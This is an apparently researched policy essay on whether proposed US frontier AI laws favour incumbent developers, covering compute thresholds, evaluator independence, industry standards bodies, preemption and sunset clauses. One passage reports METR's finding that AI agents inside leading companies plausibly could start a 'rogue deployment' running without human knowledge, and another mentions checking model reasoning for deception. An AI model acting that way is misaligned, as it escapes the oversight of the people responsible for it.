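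The danger is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for five years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5.5×10²³, which is below every threshold in the table of laws. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and it is based on how well models predict text. The computing needed for dangerous skills might fall at a different rate.

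Cheaper chips are a reason to raise a compute threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider both and choose the level that best separates dangerous models and developers from harmless ones, but could not adopt that level if it were lower than the current one. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can designate a single model below it.

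Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold while keeping the ban on lowering the financial amounts. A large company could then no longer avoid its duties by training a smaller, more efficient model, and startups would still be outside both tiers. More startups would be subject to emergency orders, but the government could issue one only against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Letting an official designate individual models, as in Europe, would affect even fewer companies. Either change would give an official more discretion, which the official could misuse.

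### Is computing power the right measure?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing used to train it. They point out that Ukraine's military uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Researchers have also built a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Both projects need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

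These examples count more against export controls on chips, which are Gupta and Reddie's main target, than against the laws described here. A drone's targeting model is not a general-purpose model, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover it at any threshold. Gupta and Reddie also object that compliance costs favour large companies. That is true for a small developer above a threshold with no financial test, but a developer below the threshold is exempt from those costs.

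*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) challenges compute thresholds more directly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models also improve with more time to think about a question, which adds nothing to the training total.

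The total computing used to train a model is becoming hard to define. Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, and lawmakers have to decide whether the computing used to generate that data counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some work is repeated. A company might also use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to use such ambiguities to stay just under the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits of how companies train their models.

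Their alternative is to regulate the company. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. That is about three times the average annual spending at which the FRONTIER Act classes a company as large. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff. A developer could not avoid these duties by running hundreds of small models together instead of one large one.

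A high spending threshold suits challengers because a startup knows how much it spends and is exempt whatever kind of model it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would weaken regulation's tendency to concentrate the market. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

Spending is still only an indirect measure of danger, and a company could build a harmful model for less than $1 billion. A developer could also arrange deals so that less spending appears in its accounts. For example, if a cloud company gave it free computing in return for shares, the computing might not be recorded as spending. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates' spending, but it defines affiliates by control, so an investor with a minority stake would probably not be one. A law could deal with this by counting such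 computing at its market price.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 already combine the two approaches. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to prepare to replace both the metric and the cutoff when the technology changes.

The obvious replacement for a compute threshold is a test of what a model can do, and Anthropic's framework suggests adding one over time. But if legal duties depended on capabilities alone, every developer would have to pay for tests to learn whether it was exempt, and the smallest would find the cost hardest to bear. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in their own models. LawAI recommends using computing power as an initial filter, complemented by capability evaluations. A developer well below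 the threshold would then not have to hire an evaluator to prove it was exempt.

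## Who gains when outside testing is required?

A developer above the threshold may well have to hire an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois bill and the Anthropic draft all require one, at least for large companies. This could favour the leaders in three ways. Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. The leaders may get the tests written to suit their own methods, so that a challenger with a different design fails. And evaluators who earn their living from a few large companies may go easy on them.

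### Compliance costs after Europe's privacy law

AI testing laws are too new for economists to have measured their effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and makes them document how they comply.

In a 2023 paper, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall effect had faded by the end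 of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

Privacy rules may favor large vendors because of customers' caution as well as vendors' compliance costs. A website owner can be liable for what vendors do with visitors' data, so a cautious owner may prefer a vendor with a large legal department. Businesses that buy AI services could reason the same way. A startup exempt from testing might still lose a sale to a competitor that can show the customer an auditor's report.

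In a 2022 paper, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied market entry and exit using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. The fall in new apps is probably the greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. But the researchers had no comparable app store that was not subject to the law, so other changes at Google may explain part of the result.

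GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles Europeans' data, however small. The American AI bills reserve most testing duties for companies above a financial threshold, so these studies probably overstate the bills' effect on startups. They are a better guide to what would happen if lawmakers dropped the thresholds.

The cost of testing could also grow if regulators come to expect what the richest companies do voluntarily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity to evaluate models from inside AI companies. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. An annual bill of $200 million would equal 6 per cent of AI spending for a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but 60 per cent for one just inside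 the tier below. Some of the money will build skills that other developers can use, so it is not the cost of testing one company. But the FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks to describe how a developer adopts "widely-accepted" industry practices, and an auditor might decide which practices qualify by looking at what the leading companies do.

How often testing is required also affects who gains. Anthropic supports a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI asked the state to copy Illinois, which chose annual audits. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so it might have less to change than its rivals. But those rivals are also incumbents that can afford the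 tests, so the proposal is more likely to inconvenience them than to exclude them from the market.

### How companies turned safety codes against rivals

A test can also exclude a company that could easily afford it. A boiler can explode if the water runs low while the fuel keeps burning, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

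The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, wrote the boiler safety code, which 46 states had adopted. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller, a competitor of Hydrolevel, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped McDonnell & Miller write to the society to ask whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. The society sent the reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

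In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had used its authority to damage a competitor. The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the majority thought that liability would encourage it to supervise its volunteers.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings. Steel was the usual material, and Indian Head made a plastic version that was cheaper to install. The National Fire Protection Association, another private body, publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. One of its expert panels had approved a proposal to permit plastic conduit, and the association's members were due to vote on it in 1980.

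Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

American law generally lets companies lobby the government together, even for a law that hurts a rival. Allied argued that it deserved the same protection because legislatures routinely adopted the code. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

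The incumbents had a safety argument in both cases. A delay might let a boiler run dry, and burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. Independent experts could have investigated either danger, but the incumbents got the result they wanted by controlling an answer in the first case and packing a meeting in the second.

AI tests could exclude a challenger in a similar way if they require a particular design. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that assessments check whether developers watermark AI-generated images and make their models' reasoning readable by humans. Google DeepMind, the company he leads, already has a watermarking system, SynthID. Readable reasoning has a safety purpose, because people can check it for signs of deception. But if a challenger built a model that reasons in numbers instead of words, and could prove in another way that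 the model is under control, the model would still fail a test that requires readable reasoning. It might pass a test that requires good evidence of control.

The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for different methods. Each IVO applicant would propose its own benchmarks and techniques, which would need approval from the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments after public notice and comment. A leader that lobbied the Under Secretary for a test suited to its own models would usually be protected from antitrust liability, unlike the steel producers, so challengers would need to use the comment process.

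### What happened when borrowers paid for credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two best-known agencies, originally charged investors for their ratings. In the early 1970s they began to charge the borrowers, who could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

Moody's began charging corporate borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap to study how charging borrowers affected ratings. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging borrowers too, its ratings rose to about the same level.

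Official recognition then protected the agencies from new competitors. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, started using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its capital rules for brokers. The SEC did not publish clear criteria for recognition. A new agency needed a national reputation to qualify, but investors had little reason to use its ratings until the SEC recognized it. The SEC recognized a few more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch by the end of 2000.

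Credit rating agencies' ratings of mortgage securities failed badly. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006.

Congress created an open application process for credit rating agencies in 2006, and in 2010 it told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The three agencies that dominated the market before these reforms still issue more than nine in ten ratings. Licensing AI evaluators could likewise create incumbents who would be hard to displace even after Congress improved the rules.

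Making the tested company pay does less harm if the company cannot choose its tester. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories also reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

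### Who evaluates frontier models today?

The US government examines unreleased models from five companies, and private evaluators do much of the other outside testing. One of them, the nonprofit METR, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. METR says that most of its income comes from donations and that it does not accept money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier companies. It says it does use significant free access to the companies' models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

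Earlier that year METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without human knowledge. METR showed some independence by publishing such an unwelcome finding, but it still depends on the companies for access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

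Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not exist yet. Anthropic's criteria for independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include not holding shares in the company under evaluation. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it does not need Anthropic's fees. But it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and would lose work if its clients began to think the models were dangerous.

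The same question arises for organisations that write benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. But OpenAI paid for the original version of FrontierMath, Epoch's difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only after launching the test. Such an arrangement would matter more if a law used benchmark scores to decide which developers it covered.

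### Evaluators in the FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, which would report on their safety practices at least every six months. Each applicant for a licence would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, disclose its sources of funding, and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Developers in the tier below would need only an annual audit by an unlicensed auditor. For these audits, the bill forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the result.

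The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. An IVO would lose its licence if it approved a model whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

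The developer would still choose its IVO, however, and the bill does not stop it from hiring a different one after a bad report. IVOs would have only a handful of potential clients. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, which would put pressure on it to write favorable reports. Congress could remove much of that pressure by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a common fund, with each developer contributing in proportion to its size. This would also make testing cheaper for the smallest company in the group.

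The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small evaluators might refuse the work because a single disaster could bankrupt them, and only a company as large as Accenture could take the risk. But the protection also gives IVOs less reason to be careful. Their main remaining incentive would be the threat of losing their licence, which would be weak if there were only two licensed IVOs and developers needed both.

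A shortage of IVOs could also hurt a challenger. A company entering the top tier after the system was running would have 90 days to retain an IVO. If the licensed IVOs were all busy with the leaders, the company could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the bill has no exception for this. Congress could fix this by starting the 90 days when an IVO becomes available to the company.

The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on the IVO market every year. The report would cover the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the industry and barriers to entry. Congress would learn of a shortage early, but would still have to act to fix it.

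The standard that IVOs would apply may favour popular products. IVOs would accept a model's safeguards if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a widely used model could pass with weaker safeguards than an equally dangerous one with few users. Judging the risk alone would treat both models alike. The court test in the Anthropic draft has the same bias towards widely used models.

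The framework Anthropic published in June called for a "qualified" evaluator, Quartz reported. Anthropic's later draft bill would only require an evaluator to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim notes that the draft would never allow the department to set standards for evaluators.

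Open registration would make it easy to become an evaluator, so a challenger could probably find one quickly and cheaply. In this respect the draft is less likely than the FRONTIER Act to exclude anyone. But open registration would also let a leading company hire a lenient evaluator and present the result to customers as an independent endorsement. A better way to keep the evaluator market open would be to license every applicant that meets published criteria and to set a deadline for each decision, as Congress did for credit rating agencies in 2006.

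A government agency could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Congress would have to fund enough expert staff, or slow testing would delay every developer.

### An industry body under public supervision

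Hassabis instead proposes a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The new body would get most of its money from the AI industry, which would allow it to hire expert staff and buy computing power.

Under this plan, developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks and exempt everything below that level. He wants a board with a majority of independent members, plus representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led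 global AI watchdog* (2026).

Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that other industry leaders liked the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC.

The exemption would spare startups that are well behind the leaders. But once passing became compulsory, the body would in effect license each frontier model, using first tests that the leading companies had helped to write. Hassabis expects the body eventually to develop secret tests, partly so that developers cannot prepare their models for the questions. Until then, the companies that helped write the tests would know them better than any challenger. The body should therefore have its own tests before it gains the power to keep a model off the market.

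In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) gives a more detailed plan. Congress would require companies above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation, which would probably grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Its rules would have the force of law, and a new federal agency could reject or change them. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, in which case the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them.

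Financial self-regulation has failed before when an industry's interests conflicted with its customers'. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and reported that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and investors paid the difference. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police the dealers. Thomas notes that the scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

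Thomas also considers the objection that incumbents would write rules to entrench themselves. He thinks the risk is smaller in AI than among stockbrokers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. To limit the risk, he relies on the federal agency and on public comments, in which challengers and their investors could object to a rule before it took effect.

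Hydrolevel lost its market after an incumbent used an interpretation of a technical code to damage its business, and the cost argument does not cover this kind of harm. Thomas's plan could make something similar easier. Major rules would go through public comment first, but minor changes, including updates to testing benchmarks, could take effect immediately. The agency could suspend them later, but a challenger whose model failed an updated test might lose months of sales while it waited for the agency to act. Companies still trying to reach the frontier would also have no seat on the board, because only companies above the thresholds would be members.

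FINRA reserves three seats on its board for small firms, and an AI body could do the same for developers below its thresholds. The body could also let any developer ask the federal agency to review a new test before it takes effect, except in an emergency.

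## Can an AI safety law be revised once the leaders have adapted to it?

A safety test that is fair to every developer at first can later favour the leaders, because they organise their work around it. Suppose a law requires an annual test that costs each developer $20 million. After a few years the leading company has automated most of the work and pays $5 million, while a newcomer still pays $20 million. Researchers then find an equally good test that would cost any developer $2 million. Switching to it would save the newcomer $18 million a year but the leader only $3 million. The leader would also lose its $15 million cost advantage, so it may well lobby to keep the old test.

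The economist Gordon Tullock's "The Transitional Gains Trap" (1975) uses taxi licences to illustrate a similar problem. New York City capped its taxis in 1937 and charged $10 for a permit, called a medallion. By 2014 buyers were paying more than $1 million for one. The early owners had made the profit, and a driver who had borrowed to buy at that price earned little from the cap but would be ruined if the city lifted it. An AI testing law could create similar defenders, including evaluators licensed to use the old method. Congress could still amend the law, but it would be functionally entrenched because the people most likely to lobby would want to keep it.

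Congress is slow, so it matters whether anyone else can correct the law. Preemption limits states, exclusivity clauses limit other federal officials, and rulemaking clauses determine what the responsible agency can change.

### Three ways to displace state law

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have overridden any state or local law that specifically targeted the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026).

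The June draft's preemption was temporary, but the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced seven weeks later, has no end date for preemption or for anything else except individual emergency orders. Its preemption is narrower, however. The June draft would have displaced California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave that law alone, because it displaces disclosure rules only where they concern catastrophic risk.

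| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Frontier AI laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, plus state suspensions of a model over catastrophic risk |
| End of preemption | Three years after enactment | None | None reported |
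| What the Commerce Department can change | Minimum standards and key definitions | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, rules for evaluators, and coverage thresholds (upwards only) | No standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, exempts more companies from state rules than it places under federal duties. The duties begin at 10²⁶ training operations, but the bill exempts every "artificial intelligence developer" from state rules on the three subjects, and defines the term as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. This helps small challengers, who would face neither federal nor state duties. It would also prevent a state from requiring safety audits of a dangerous model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations. If the Under Secretary for AI Security raised the compute threshold at one of the reviews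 held every two years, the developers released from federal duties would still be exempt from state ones.

The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would block existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might have to decide whether a duty California imposed in 2025 is new. The sponsors clearly think it is. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

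### What officials could change without Congress

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. If a cheaper and equally good way of assessing risk appeared, the Under Secretary could rewrite the requirements to allow it. The bill follows the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and lets anyone, including a challenger to the current leaders, petition for a change. The agency could refuse, and courts rarely overturn such refusals.

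The Under Secretary could not change the definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 separate criminals do $5 million of damage each, the total would be $5 billion, but no incident would reach the $1 billion threshold. States could still require disclosure or audits for that kind of harm, because the preemption clause uses the same definition. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that many AI bills treat the technology as static and may not fit later models. The June draft handled this better by letting the Commerce Department update key definitions.

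The exclusivity clause would protect developers from a president or agency that wants to avoid the bill's procedure for emergency orders, but it would also make that procedure harder to replace. Courts could not read any other law as authorising a restriction on the same grounds unless that law expressly referred to the clause. If Congress later gave a new AI agency broad safety powers and forgot to include the reference, a company could argue in court that the agency had no power to restrict its model. American courts generally hold that one Congress cannot bind the next in this way, so the company might lose, but the model could stay in use during the lawsuit.

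Anthropic's draft also has an exclusivity clause, as Stanciuc reported, and the Commerce Department would have no power to strengthen the standards. Hashim points out that because the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. He contrasts this with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that displaces state rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

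The draft also conflicts with what Anthropic had published four months earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and wrote that preemption should be "surgical". He also suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models improved, which someone must have the power to do. In the essay Axios quoted that month, he complained that legislation "moves very slowly".

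After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption wording. The minimum federal standards that Amodei proposed in November would let a state correct a federal rule that had become too weak, but not one that had become too burdensome, because a state cannot excuse a company from a federal duty.

Khan found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's June blueprint, which specified preemption of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted a law in that form, the companies would get relief from state law immediately, while most of their new federal duties would depend on work that officials had yet to do.

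### Would fifty state laws hurt small companies most?

The best argument that federal preemption protects challengers is that following many different state laws burdens them more than incumbents. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. If each state has its own definitions, forms and deadlines, the company needs lawyers to follow all of them. If each state law cost $50,000 a year to follow, fifty would cost $2.5 million. That would be a quarter of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year, but trivial for an incumbent.

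The argument applies much better to some state laws than to others. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers have to comply with it too, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan pointed out. But the heavier duties in California's and New York's frontier safety laws fall only on large companies, so displacing those duties would do little for startups. If Congress wanted to protect small developers, it could displace state duties only for companies below a revenue threshold.

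Large companies also have a fair complaint if state laws conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied earlier cases of federal preemption and found that differing state laws are rarely enough on their own to justify it. The industry must also have a truly national market, in which the savings from a single rule outweigh the benefits of local choice. AI developers probably meet that condition, but so far the state laws differ only moderately. The differences may grow if Massachusetts requires more frequent evaluations than Illinois. Even then, Congress could let one audit satisfy every state without preventing states from writing new rules.

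States have also been a source of revisions. CSIS describes them as laboratories for different kinds of AI law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the June draft's safety provisions borrowed heavily from recent state laws. Under permanent preemption, Congress would have fewer state experiments to borrow from when updating its own law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

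A 2025 draft budget bill contained a much blunter form of preemption, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported Amodei's argument that ten years was longer than anyone could foresee the technology and that the ban might leave the country with no oversight at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The 2026 texts would replace the state laws with federal duties, which answers part of Amodei's objection. But two of the three have no known end date, so their preemption could last much longer than ten years.

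### What a sunset clause does

Anyone who wants to change a permanent law has to get a bill through both houses of Congress and past the president. A determined minority can usually block the bill, especially in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. With a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the law have to pass a bill instead. Jacob Gersen argued in "Temporary Legislation" (2007) that temporary laws also suit uncertain subjects, because legislators can act early and decide again once they know more.

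A scheduled review is much weaker if the law has no expiry date. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to report regularly on how the law is working. If the legislature ignores the recommendations, the old rule stays in force and whoever benefits from it keeps that advantage.

The effect of a sunset clause depends on which part of the law expires. If the safety duties expired but the preemption of state laws continued, the leading companies could escape both federal and state rules by blocking renewal. If only preemption expired, they would have to ask Congress to renew it, and safety advocates and challengers could demand improvements in return. DLA Piper reports that the June draft's transparency and auditing duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress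 had then deadlocked, the displaced state laws would generally have become enforceable again, returning the country to roughly its present position.

A three-year sunset may come too soon for a useful review. If Congress added one to the FRONTIER Act and the government licensed the first independent verification organization nine months after enactment, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, and its first report could take six months more. That report would arrive after 27 months, nine months before the deadline, and Congress would probably see only one more from each evaluator before deciding. But three years is also a long time in AI, and a rule that was excluding challengers would continue to do so until then. Combining annual agency updates with a somewhat later sunset would work better than either alone.

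### Do legislatures review expiring laws or just renew them?

Sunset reviews have a mixed record. Texas has one of the most active systems, with a legislative commission whose staff examine each state agency before its expiry date. Since 1977, Texas has abolished or merged roughly 90 agencies after these reviews. Occupational licences have been much harder to remove. Many states adopted sunset reviews for their licensing boards, yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in a 2015 study that states had abolished the licensing of an occupation only eight times in 40 years. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again thirty years later. Licence holders have a strong reason to attend the reviews, but people who might have entered the occupation usually don't know about them.

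Lawmakers can also renew a law without updating its most important part. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made certain states and counties get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress wrote this as a five-year measure and renewed it four times. In 2006, after long hearings, it extended the requirement for 25 years but still used voting data from 1964, 1968 and 1972 to decide which places were covered. A new formula would have reopened the argument about which states to include and endangered the agreement to renew. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula, largely because it was out of date. A Congress renewing an AI law could likewise keep an old compute threshold to avoid an argument over changing it.

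Renewal deadlines have worked better when damaging evidence reached the public first. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a law that Congress must renew every five years. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA require safety studies of drugs already on sale. Congress had also repeatedly renewed the surveillance provision that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, Congress ended it when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. In both cases, members who wanted reform could threaten to block the renewal of a law that powerful people needed.

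The FDA law also supports the main objection to sunset clauses, that every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its targets, including how quickly it will review new drugs, with the industry that pays the fees. Rebecca Kysar argued in a 2006 article that expiring tax breaks let politicians collect contributions from the same companies repeatedly. Congress extended the research tax credit more than a dozen times between 1981 and 2015, when it made the credit permanent. OpenAI or Anthropic could send experienced staff to every renewal of an AI law, while a startup might exist for only one renewal and miss it.

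An unrelated dispute can also delay the renewal of an expiring law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange warnings about attacks without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency were helping to hold up the act's long-term renewal. Congress sometimes lets a safety rule expire, as it did in 2004 with the ten-year federal ban on assault weapons.

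These risks are a reason to let preemption expire while making the safety duties permanent. If Congress then failed to act, the leaders would have to obey state laws again, and the federal duties would still apply. Small developers would need a separate, permanent exemption from the state rules, or the lapse would hurt them too. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress does not have to settle the division of power between federal and state governments all at once, which makes temporary preemption easier to defend.

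Congress would also need evidence about competition before the deadline. The FRONTIER Act requires annual reports on the market for evaluators, but none on whether its rules keep AI developers from entering or growing. A year before preemption expires, the Government Accountability Office could report how much companies of different sizes had spent on compliance, which developers had quit, and whether a cheaper test would protect the public equally well. It should interview companies that had left the market or decided not to enter, because they would be the least likely to lobby Congress.

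## How have courts dealt with rules that protect incumbents?

A developer shut out of the market by an AI law could sue instead of waiting for Congress to revise it. Its chances would depend on how closely judges examined the law. American judges have generally examined rules that protect politicians more closely than rules that protect businesses, though they have become more reluctant to interfere in elections since about 1990. In business cases, they are strictest when competitors make the rules.

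### Unequal districts

In *Colegrove v. Green* (1946), the Supreme Court turned away a complaint about unequal districts in Illinois, sixteen years before *Baker v. Carr* opened the federal courts to similar complaints like Tennessee's. Justice Felix Frankfurter told voters to look to their state legislature or to Congress. Issacharoff explains that this was no help because the state's legislators owed their seats to the unequal districts, and its elected judges answered to the same political forces.

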